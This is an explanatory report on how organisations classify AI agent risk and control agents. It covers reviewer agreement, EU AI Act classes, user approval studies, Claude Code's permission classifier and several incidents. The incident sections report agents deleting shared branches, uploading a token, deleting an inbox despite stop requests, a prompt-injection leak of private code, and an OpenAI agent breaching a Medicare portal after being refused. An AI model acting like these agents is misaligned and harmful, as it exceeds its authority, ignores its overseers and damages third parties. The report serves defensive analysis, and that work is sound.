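Guidance and products aren't evidence that the controls prevent harm. Khoo and colleagues leave testing their risks and controls to future work. Huang says the examples are real but doesn't name the organisations or give results. Microsoft's documentation explains how to set up a policy. A company can try the policy on its own traffic in report-only mode, which counts the requests the policy would block but doesn't show which of them would have caused damage.

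The case studies come closest to a test because they describe systems in use. Dayos retired its old ticketing software in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study doesn't report how often the agent was wrong, although the fortnightly audits should produce that figure. An error rate for each tier would show whether Dayos set the boundaries between tiers correctly, and whether the 60% of tickets that no engineer sees in advance are as harmless as the table implies.

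## Do different people put the same use case in the same risk class?

A control matrix applies the same controls to similar requests only if people give them the same risk label. Suppose Dana's procurement assistant is about to order letterhead for 250 euros from a printer that accepts cancellations for two hours. One reviewer might rate the order as medium risk because Dana can cancel it. Another might rate it as high risk because she is unlikely to notice a mistake in time. The purchasing system would enforce either label correctly, but the results would differ. Under the example matrix, an order on Dana's behalf needs her approval if it is high risk but not if it is medium risk. If the assistant orders in its own right, the label determines whether the order is allowed.

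Some disagreements about risk class don't change which controls apply. For example, under the matrix, medium-risk and high-risk requests are both refused when an agent impersonates a person. A company can concentrate on the boundaries where a different label brings different controls.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two reviewers separately decide which of 100 use cases are high risk:

| | Second reviewer: high | Second reviewer: not high | Total |
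|---|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer: high** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **First reviewer: not high** | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 12 + 72 = 84 use cases. That sounds good, but they would often agree even if each of them handed out 20 "high" labels at random:

chance agreement = (0.2 × 0.2) + (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.68

Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. It measures how far the reviewers have got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

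κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial". In this example, the reviewers agreed on only 12 of the 28 use cases that at least one of them rated as high risk, which the 84% figure doesn't show.

Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If both reviewers had rated half the use cases as high risk, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68. A company should therefore look at the whole table before comparing its score with anyone else's. With three or more classes, ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between low and high as no worse than one between low and medium, but weighted versions correct this.

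A high kappa doesn't mean that the labels are right. Two reviewers who both believe that every supplier accepts returns will put the letterhead order in the same risk class, and both may be wrong.

### The EU's risk classes

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties by risk class, and most accounts of it describe four classes. The Act bans systems with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. It imposes transparency duties for limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, and almost no duties for minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) instead counts three classes, because some legal scholars don't regard limited risk as a separate level.

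The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. The second covers a list of uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement.

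Dana's assistant falls in the highest tier of the TrustX framework, but it would probably not be high risk under the Act, because buying stationery isn't in any of the listed areas. The assistant could become high risk if the company used it to screen job applicants. The company could then also take on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system or puts it on the market under their own name.

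According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), a legal summary of the draft, human approval doesn't change a system's risk class, because it doesn't change what the system is for. But under TrustX, an agent's autonomy score falls if a person approves every action. A reviewer who uses both schemes could easily assume that approval has the same effect in each.

The EU has postponed the rules for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

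### A test with 78 practitioners

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not*, studied how 78 employees of a large industrial company classified AI systems under the Act. The participants used a web tool that turns the law into a decision tree. In outline, it asks:

1. Does the Act apply to this system, given where people use it and what the Act exempts?
2. Does the system meet the Act's definition of AI?
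3. Does its purpose include a prohibited practice?
4. Does it fall under the listed product laws or high-risk uses, and does an exception apply?
5. Does it interact directly with people, generate content, recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data?

A system can come out as both high risk and limited risk. Two legal experts checked the tool's logic.

In the first phase, 11 employees each classified a real system from their own work while at least two researchers observed through a shared screen. One system checked service descriptions for a procurement team, and another looked for fights in video from trains. In the second phase, 67 employees worked alone with an improved version of the tool. The tool logged how long they spent on each question and which help they opened, and they filled in a questionnaire afterwards.

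People had trouble with several of the Act's terms, including "AI system". The Commission has since published guidance on that definition, but the guidance excludes some systems for their "limited capacity" to analyse patterns and doesn't specify how limited that capacity must be. "Safety component" was even harder, because the Act and the EU's machinery rules define it differently. An engineer who knew the machinery definition could misclassify a system without noticing.

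The question about product laws required knowledge that few employees have. The Act refers to 20 sets of rules, and a user has to know whether any of them requires an outside assessment of the product. Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of them named this one.

People also struggled to classify systems that had many functions or were still in development. When considering prohibited practices, several participants thought about how someone might misuse the system instead of what it was for, which often led them to the wrong class. It would be a similar mistake to call the procurement assistant a surveillance system because somebody could use its order history to monitor Dana.

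Participants opened definitions and worked examples more than any other help, while links to the legal text were the least useful. Only six of the 67 participants clicked to see an expert's contact details, yet access to an expert was rated highest in the questionnaire. Schnitzer and colleagues explain that people valued an expert highly when they needed one and were otherwise indifferent. In the first phase, only half of those who answered felt confident using the tool without assistance.

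The paper concludes that this support improved confidence and made classification more consistent. The evidence for greater confidence is reasonable, but the evidence for consistency is weak. Each person classified their own system, so there are no paired ratings from which to calculate a kappa or estimate how often two people would disagree. The paper describes misclassifications but gives no error rate, and the study had no comparison group working without the support. Its findings on where people get stuck are useful to anyone writing a questionnaire.

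### Four raters and 87 requirements

Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, measured agreement on legal requirements rather than use cases. They split the Act's rules for high-risk systems into 87 requirements. Four raters decided whether each requirement mainly addressed a risk specific to AI, a management process or documentation.

The raters had a codebook with definitions and decision rules. They practised on 21 of the 87 requirements, comparing answers and revising the codebook until their agreement reached 0.61, and then rated all 87. The table shows their agreement by category, measured with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

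| Category | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Risk specific to AI | 0.61 |
| Management process | 0.66 |
| Documentation | 0.73 |
| Choice among all three | 0.69 |

After the training, the raters' overall kappa was 0.69, which means that about 80% of pairs of ratings matched if the raters used the categories in about the same proportions as in the final results. They agreed least on whether a requirement concerned an AI risk, which takes more judgement than recognising a demand for documents. For that category, the kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.77.

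The practice rounds may have raised the score, because the raters had already discussed almost a quarter of the requirements. All four also worked in AI at the same institution. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that agreement within such a group shows that people can apply the codebook consistently but doesn't show that they apply it correctly.

Trained specialists with a shared codebook still disagreed regularly, most often about risk, and that is more useful for a company to know than the 0.69 figure. The figure is a poor basis for predicting how closely a company's reviewers will agree on agents, because all four raters could read the same fixed sentence for each legal requirement, whereas two people assessing a procurement assistant may have different ideas of what it does.

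### Automated classification

Software could apply one interpretation to every case. Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, tested a language model on 339 short descriptions of AI systems. For each description, the model looked up relevant articles of the Act and then assigned one of the four classes.

| Class | Share of cases found | Share of labels that were correct | F1 |
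|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 89% | 86% | 0.87 |
| High risk | 88% | 82% | 0.85 |
| Limited risk | 88% | 51% | 0.65 |
| Minimal risk | 29% | 97% | 0.45 |

F1 combines the first two figures into a score from 0 to 1, and a low value for either pulls it down. The model did well on the two highest classes, but it recognised only 29% of the minimal-risk systems and seems to have classified most of the rest as limited risk. This error would give a company unnecessary work rather than leave a dangerous system without controls.

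The good results for the highest classes are less impressive because another language model wrote each description to fit a specified class. For the prohibited class, it had to describe systems that clearly broke the law. Real systems seldom come with such clear descriptions, and the 11 practitioners in the observed study had trouble even deciding what counted as their system.

Some of the benchmark's labels are doubtful too. Davvetas and colleagues point out that a system for manipulating voters through social media, which the benchmark labels as high risk, might be prohibited. They also define limited risk partly by Article 10 of the Act, on data governance, although that article sets requirements for high-risk systems. A classifier that followed the law on this point could score lower. Davvetas and colleagues present the test as a demonstration and call for legal experts to check the data.

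A perfectly consistent classifier would still make mistakes, and it would make the same ones every time. It could still be useful as another reviewer, prompting a person to look again when their classifications differ.

### One framework, different ratings

Labels can be inconsistent even within one paper, as in the TrustX framework by Liu and colleagues. They give the typical transaction agent the lowest score for authority to act, although such agents make payments. They expect code autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, to be low risk but then rate it as medium. They also use a question-answering agent as an example of two types, which fall into different tiers.

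| Agent | Lower rating and examples of its controls | Higher rating and examples of its controls |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction agent | Tier 2, if authority to act scores 1: limits on behaviour, a kill switch, enhanced monitoring | Tier 3, if authority to act scores 3: outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators |
| Code autocomplete | Tier 1, as the paper expects: documentation, basic human oversight, audit logs | Tier 2, by its scores: limits on behaviour, a kill switch, enhanced monitoring |
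| Question-answering agent | Tier 2, as a knowledge assistant: limits on behaviour, a kill switch, enhanced monitoring | Tier 3, as a decision support system: outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators |

The choice matters most for the transaction agent. At tier 2, Dana's company could start using the agent without an outside validator. At tier 3, the agent might need the board's approval as well.

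Correcting the transaction agent's score for either authority to act or memory would be enough to move it to tier 3. The paper gives the agent a 2 for memory, which is the score for memory within one session, but describes it as able to use account history from earlier sessions. That is long-term memory, which scores 3.

Code autocomplete reaches tier 2 because it keeps a memory of the session and may have access to confidential source code. That reasoning fits the rubric, but by the same reasoning almost any autocomplete tool a company uses on its own code would not qualify for the low tier. The tool's developers would then have to add a kill switch, even though its suggestions do nothing until somebody accepts them.

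The question-answering agent's rating depends on whether the reviewer is thinking of regulated data or data that is only confidential. A company would give the agent the same rating under both names if it scored the data the agent actually handles.

Small scoring errors also matter more when a single high score determines the tier. Suppose an agent deserves no score of 3, but each reviewer has a 5% chance of wrongly giving it a 3 on each of the twelve dimensions. If the errors are independent, the chance that one reviewer puts the agent in tier 3 is:

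1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%

If their errors were independent, two reviewers who each score any single dimension correctly 95% of the time would put the same agent in different tiers about half the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation shows why a detailed rubric doesn't guarantee a consistent tier. Liu and colleagues name subjective scoring as a main limitation and report no test of agreement between users.

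### Why reviewers disagree

Vague terms are the most obvious cause. The AI Act defines risk by combining the probability of harm with its severity, and Gasiola and colleagues show that each part of this definition allows several readings. Probability depends on the event. If one order in 1,000 goes to the wrong address, the risk per order is 0.1%. If the company places 2,000 orders a year, the chance of at least one wrong delivery is:

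1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 86%

Two reviewers of the same use case could honestly disagree about how likely harm is, with one writing "very unlikely" and the other "almost certain". Severity is also hard to compare because some harms, such as a loss of privacy, have no natural unit.

The risk class also depends on how reviewers combine likelihood and severity. Suppose a fraudulent change to the supplier register has a 0.1% chance of costing 500,000 euros, and a toner mix-up has a 50% chance of costing 1,000. A reviewer who multiplies likelihood by cost gets an expected loss of 500 euros for each and would put them in the same class. A reviewer who considers severity first would put the register in a higher class. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implies considering severity first, since it bans some practices however rarely they would cause harm.

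General-purpose agents cause a different problem, because reviewers may be rating different uses. One person thinks of the procurement assistant as a way to buy toner, while another remembers that it can also read email and search the web. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system's purpose depends on what its provider says about it. If the instructions and marketing present the system as suitable for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes it.

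Sometimes reviewers disagree and are both right because they rated different versions of the assistant. If one rates it in March and another in June, after it has gained a tool for changing bank details, their ratings should differ. Dating each rating would make such cases easier to recognise.

Reviewers may also prefer a low rating, because a high one means more work for the team that owns the agent. The AI Act lets providers declare for themselves that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing a method that produces a low rating. For example, a provider could estimate the probability of harm only from recorded harms and then record very little. If it records no harms, the estimated probability and the estimated risk are both zero.

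Dividing a system into harmless-looking parts is another way to lower its rating. The law firm Freshfields reports that the draft guidelines rule this out, including for groups of agents whose actions are connected. Under the draft, a part can stay outside the high-risk class only if it is genuinely separate, does purely procedural or preparatory work and doesn't contribute to the high-risk purpose.

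Kappa alone won't reveal this kind of bias. In the earlier example, each reviewer gave eight "high" ratings that the other didn't. Suppose instead that the agent's owner and an independent reviewer agree on the same 84 use cases, but only the reviewer rates the other 16 as high risk. Kappa barely changes, from 0.50 to 0.52, but the one-sided split suggests that owners underrate their own agents' risk, whereas the even split looks like ordinary uncertainty.

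### Choosing a remedy

Worked examples are the cheapest remedy, and the practitioners used them heavily. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend an official catalogue of classified systems that explains each step, and the Commission's draft guidelines include examples of systems that are and aren't high risk. Dana's company could write its own:

- Toner from a supplier that accepts returns for 14 days is medium risk, because the company can recover its money after a mistake.
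- Printed letterhead with a two-hour cancellation period is high risk, because nobody checks orders that often.
- Any change to the supplier register is high risk, because every department relies on it.

The letterhead example is the most valuable because it settles a borderline case and gives a reason that people can also apply to business cards. The company also has to check its examples against its own rules, because an example like the TrustX autocomplete tool, which has one tier in the guidance and another in the scores, would confuse people.

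A second reviewer can find disagreements that examples haven't settled, but only if both people rate the agent before discussing it. At half an hour per rating, a company with 300 agents would need 150 hours to review each agent once and 300 hours to review each twice. It could start with a second review of 60 agents, which would take 30 hours and show which questions cause the most disagreement. At least one reviewer should come from outside the team that owns the agent, because colleagues with the same training and deadline may make the same mistakes.

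The company also needs a way to settle disagreements between reviewers. The study of 87 requirements weighted each rater's vote by confidence. That is reasonable for sorting sentences but risky for sorting agents, because three confident reviewers could outvote the only one who has read the printer's cancellation policy.

Reviewers will probably agree more often when they rate single actions instead of whole use cases, because "Can we cancel this order tomorrow?" is easier to answer than "How risky is procurement?" Neither of the studies with human raters tested this, and the answer to a narrow question can still be wrong, as the transaction agent's score for authority to act shows. More importantly, software can sometimes answer for the reviewer. If the supplier register includes each supplier's cancellation period, the purchasing system can put the letterhead order in the right class without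 anyone's opinion. Ratings of single actions still can't replace a rating of the whole agent.

Rounding up means using the higher class whenever reviewers disagree. It resembles the strict default for unrated tools, and it stops an owner from lowering a rating on their own. In the first example, it would put 28 use cases in the high-risk class, although each reviewer put only 20 there. The eight extra cases would lead to more approval requests, and the matrix would block any of them in which an agent acts in its own right. Rounding up also doesn't correct a mistake that both reviewers make.

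Rounding up works particularly badly with a rubric in which one high score decides the tier. With the 5% error rate above, the chance that at least one of two reviewers wrongly puts a medium-risk agent in tier 3 is about 71%. The reviewers should therefore compare their scores on each dimension before they compare tiers. If they differ only on whether the assistant keeps a long-term memory, they can check its configuration and correct the score. They then need to round up only for disputes that the facts can't settle, such as how much harm a leaked price list would do.

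## Where do these controls fail in practice?

Assigning disputed cases to a higher risk class sends more requests to a person, which helps only if the person reads them. Under the example matrix, Dana must approve any order she can't cancel. If she approves the procurement assistant's requests without reading them, the approval step delays orders without protecting the company.

The best data on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A better measure is how often they refuse a harmful request.

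Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Anthropic also gave the same commands to a classifier, a language model that decides in the user's place. The totals it published imply this table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
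|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Using both would have caught only 89.6%, because the testers caught just six commands that the classifier missed. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

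The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Dana, who might check an order more carefully if it were charged to her budget. Anthropic also used the results to justify making the classifier its default. Still, the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on any policy that treats a click as proof of review. Adding a second approver may not help much. If two people each missed 86.4% of dangerous requests, and their mistakes were independent, both would approve about 75% of them.

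### Approval without review

People who get too many permission requests often turn them off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had used a mode that skips permission checks or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Some rules are also much broader than they look. A user who lets the agent run any Python program has allowed nearly everything, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Anthropic found that 43% of users had rules like this, in addition to the 5% who had explicitly allowed every shell command.

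*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

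Paying closer attention doesn't help when an approval request leaves out necessary details. If the purchasing system shows Dana only "order 4471", she has to guess whether to approve it. She needs to see the supplier, the goods, the total and whether she can cancel. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly cared whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened. How closely they watched an agent depended partly on how much time they had and how tired they were.

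### Rules that people write in advance

A user can decide some permissions once, by telling the agent to always allow an action, always ask first or never do it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this approach with two others. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an assistant through the same simulated day. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were part of the assigned task and seven went beyond it, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

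One group approved or refused every action, and a second group decided only on actions that a model had not already allowed. The third group wrote a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
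| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest excess actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved 133 of the 199 excess actions they were asked about. Only 15 excess actions went ahead under an "allow" rule. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 excess actions without a further prompt.

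Some of the approvals may have been sensible. In every group, most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but not alarming. The simulation also involved no real money. Yan assigned some later recruits directly to the rules group, which weakens the comparison because assignment was not fully random. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that approved everything remained statistically reliable.

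The result suggests that a company should decide the obvious cases itself instead of giving employees a page of rules where they can choose "ask" for every rule. The example matrix already does this for cancellable toner orders and changes to bank details.

Such rules also need accurate information about each tool. In a separate test, Yan used a language model to sort 120 tools by what they do, and simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered. Sending the model's less confident answers to the user cut this to 11%, but the model was confident in many of its wrong answers.

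### Predicting what the user would say

Software can also try to predict the user's answer. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studies how people decide which data an agent may use, so that a system can make similar decisions for them. It first asked participants about their privacy concerns, to bring out the preferences they might express when training an assistant. Asking this first could also make their answers more cautious than their everyday choices.

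Janus, a system that Zhou and Zhang survey, applies the user's saved rules first and passes the remaining calls to an assistant that can consult the user. The assistant can also turn one decision into a broader rule, but Yan notes that tests with simulated users showed such a rule may not fit a later case. If Dana has approved three toner orders from Birch, she would probably approve a fourth, but those approvals aren't evidence that she would approve sending Birch's payments to a new bank account. Like other context, a prediction of what she would approve shouldn't expand the permissions she has granted.

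The classifier in Claude Code is a related design. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March as an alternative to switching off permission checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works:

1. Read-only tools and edits inside the project go ahead without a classifier check.
2. A fast filter examines the remaining actions and leans towards blocking.
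3. If the filter objects, the model reasons about the action more carefully before deciding.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system turns to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results from its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decisions, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly.

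In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. This is only about nine misses, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic says the classifier is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

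### Approving one exact operation

A request can also tie the user's approval to exact details, as the example matrix does with a fingerprint of Dana's order. SUDP, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, keeps the credentials with a separate custodian. The user approves a standard description of the operation, and the custodian carries out only the operation that matches that description.

This makes each approval more meaningful, but it would produce more requests if every tool call needed its own approval. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping the calls that carry out one decision. Dana could approve "12 toner cartridges from Birch, up to 450 euros, delivered to the print room", and the assistant could then check the stock, enter the address and place the order without asking again.

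People seem more willing to challenge larger proposals. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown, compared with 3% of requests for individual permissions. The difference suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that they would catch more harm, because they may reject many plans for being poor rather than dangerous.

### A coding agent deletes shared work

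Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. In an example adapted from the log for Anthropic's engineering article, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work in a software project). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server whose names matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on one computer. Other entries include an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and one that tried to change the structure of a production database, which holds live data.

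No attacker was involved when the agent deleted shared branches. Anthropic describes such agents as overeager, meaning that they tried to help but took more initiative than the user intended. A rule against outsiders would not have prevented the deletion, but a server that blocked deletion of shared branches would have, however the agent interpreted the user's request.

Yan recounts a case in which a safety researcher's only control over an open-source agent was an instruction to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. If the agent's credential had allowed it only to read mail, the deletions would have failed.

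### An outsider reaches private code

Prompt injection has also exposed private code repositories on GitHub, as Kim and colleagues report in their survey. This is another example of the confused deputy problem.

Asking the owner for approval might not stop such an attack, because a coding agent's request to read code looks routine. A policy could instead keep work on public and private repositories in separate sessions, or use a rule like the Trust Ratchet to stop an agent from publishing anything after it has read private code.

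### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

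OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, that the agent had made the server follow its instructions "without a private account or password". The agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, deleted data or kept access. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, Australia's deputy prime minister also said the portal held aggregated statistics, not individual records. The article says the Medicare portal itself first refused the agent's request.

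By 12 August, 54 days after the breach, OpenAI had documented it during a review of old training and evaluation runs. It waited until 10 September to email an address meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia saw the message almost 36 hours later. The government's own systems had not detected the breach, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would examine that failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

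The table compares the three incidents on the same questions. The organisations didn't publish risk classes for these actions, so those in the third row come from the example matrix.

| Question | Deleted branches | Private repositories | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which identity did the agent use? | Probably the user's | One with access to the repositories | None that the portal could check |
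| Whose authority did it hold? | The user's, through a vague request | The repository owner's, turned to an attacker's purpose | OpenAI's for the research, but nobody's for the non-public files |
| How would the matrix class the action? | High risk, because others relied on the branches | High risk if the code was sensitive, though each step was only a read | Low risk for public statistics, high for internal files |
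| Which control would have applied? | Approval of a list of named branches, or protection on the server | A ban on publishing after reading private code | A repaired portal, or a limit on which sites the agent could contact |

### Agents that don't identify themselves

Most rules in a control matrix depend on the requester's identity. Dana's company can cap the procurement assistant at 2,000 euros because it issued the assistant's credential. The Medicare portal received requests from a visitor with no account, so a rule for "research agents" or "agents acting for OpenAI" would have had no identity to match. NIST's planned project also leaves untrusted external agents for later.

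An agent may also present an identity that isn't its own. In Scimex's *Expert Reaction*, an expert describes an incident in which an agent found a vulnerability, obtained credentials and moved through several systems. A service that receives stolen credentials finds a matching rule and applies it, even though the rule was meant for the credentials' owner.

A service that restricts only the agents that identify themselves gives them a reason to stay anonymous. Suppose a supplier's website lets unknown visitors look up 60 prices a minute but limits declared agents to ten. A developer who wants more prices can simply leave out the declaration. The rule should instead satisfy:

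A(unidentified) ⊆ A(identified agent)

Here A is the set of actions each visitor may take. The website could allow unknown visitors 10 lookups a minute and raise the limit to 60 for agents with a verified identity. Human customers who hadn't signed in would also face the lower limit.

Identification alone probably wouldn't have protected the Medicare files, because the portal was already supposed to withhold them from anonymous visitors and the agent got past that restriction. A verified identity could have helped afterwards. If Services Australia had noticed the requests in June and seen OpenAI's name on them, it could have contacted the company then instead of waiting until September for an email.

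The portal needed limits that apply to every requester:

- **Separate storage.** If the public server holds only public statistics, a visitor who takes control of it finds no internal data there.
- **Least privilege for the server itself.** A program that produces reports needs to read certain tables, but it doesn't need to create files.
- **Alarms for unusual behaviour.** A new file on a server that should only answer queries is suspicious whether a person or an agent put it there.
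- **Repairs and retirement.** A service that no longer gets security updates should come off the public internet.

A limit on the number of requests can slow an agent that copies a million records, but it would be less useful for protecting a settings file, because a single successful request may be enough to expose it.

Australia has taken up the last of these measures. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the government told departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems. Such repairs would also protect the portal from human attackers, but they can't let a trusted researcher's agent see more than an anonymous visitor can. The service still needs identity and delegation for that.

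The developer is in a better position than the website because it knows which agents it is running. OpenAI could send its agents' requests through a gateway that permits only approved sites, or it could monitor their traffic. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and raises an alarm if they use the internet in unexpected ways. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), he said this allowed OpenAI to report another improper access, to a crime research database in New South Wales, within 48 hours. That was much faster than the 83 days between the Medicare breach and the email, but the monitoring did not stop the agent from getting in.

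Outside services can't count on developers to tell them when agents misbehave. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. In November, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted a review's recommendations to make AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government also plans a regulator that can impose significant penalties, under legislation due in 2027. The reporting duty wouldn't depend on agents identifying themselves to websites, but companies would still have to notice what their agents had done.

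### Was the policy wrong, or did nobody apply it?

These failures need different repairs. If the policy would have allowed the action even with every check working, the company has to change the policy. Otherwise, it has to find out how the action got past the check.

The leak from private repositories is a policy failure. An agent with permission to read private code and publish text can pass every check while it leaks the code. Stronger authentication would not prevent this, because it only verifies which agent is acting. The deleted branches are probably a policy failure too, because the agent's access let it delete shared work in response to a vague request.

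At the Medicare portal, the rule barring the public from internal files was right, but the software failed to enforce it, so a stricter rule in the same software would have been just as easy to get round. The researcher's rule in the inbox case was also right, but it existed only as an instruction to the agent. OpenAI's part in the Medicare case is harder to classify, because the company said its models took actions it didn't intend, and a company's intentions restrain an agent only if some control enforces them.

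Human approval can fail because nobody applies the policy or because the policy itself is flawed. The first happens when a user has switched off permission requests. The second happens when the user sees a dangerous request and approves it. The system has then followed the policy, but the policy relies on a user who approves 97% of requests.

Dana's company can look for missing checks by comparing its purchases with its policy decisions. If the purchasing system placed 1,000 orders last month but the policy decision point recorded only 940 approvals, at least 60 orders went ahead without approval. No change to the company's matrix would have stopped those orders, because the purchasing system placed them without needing an approval.
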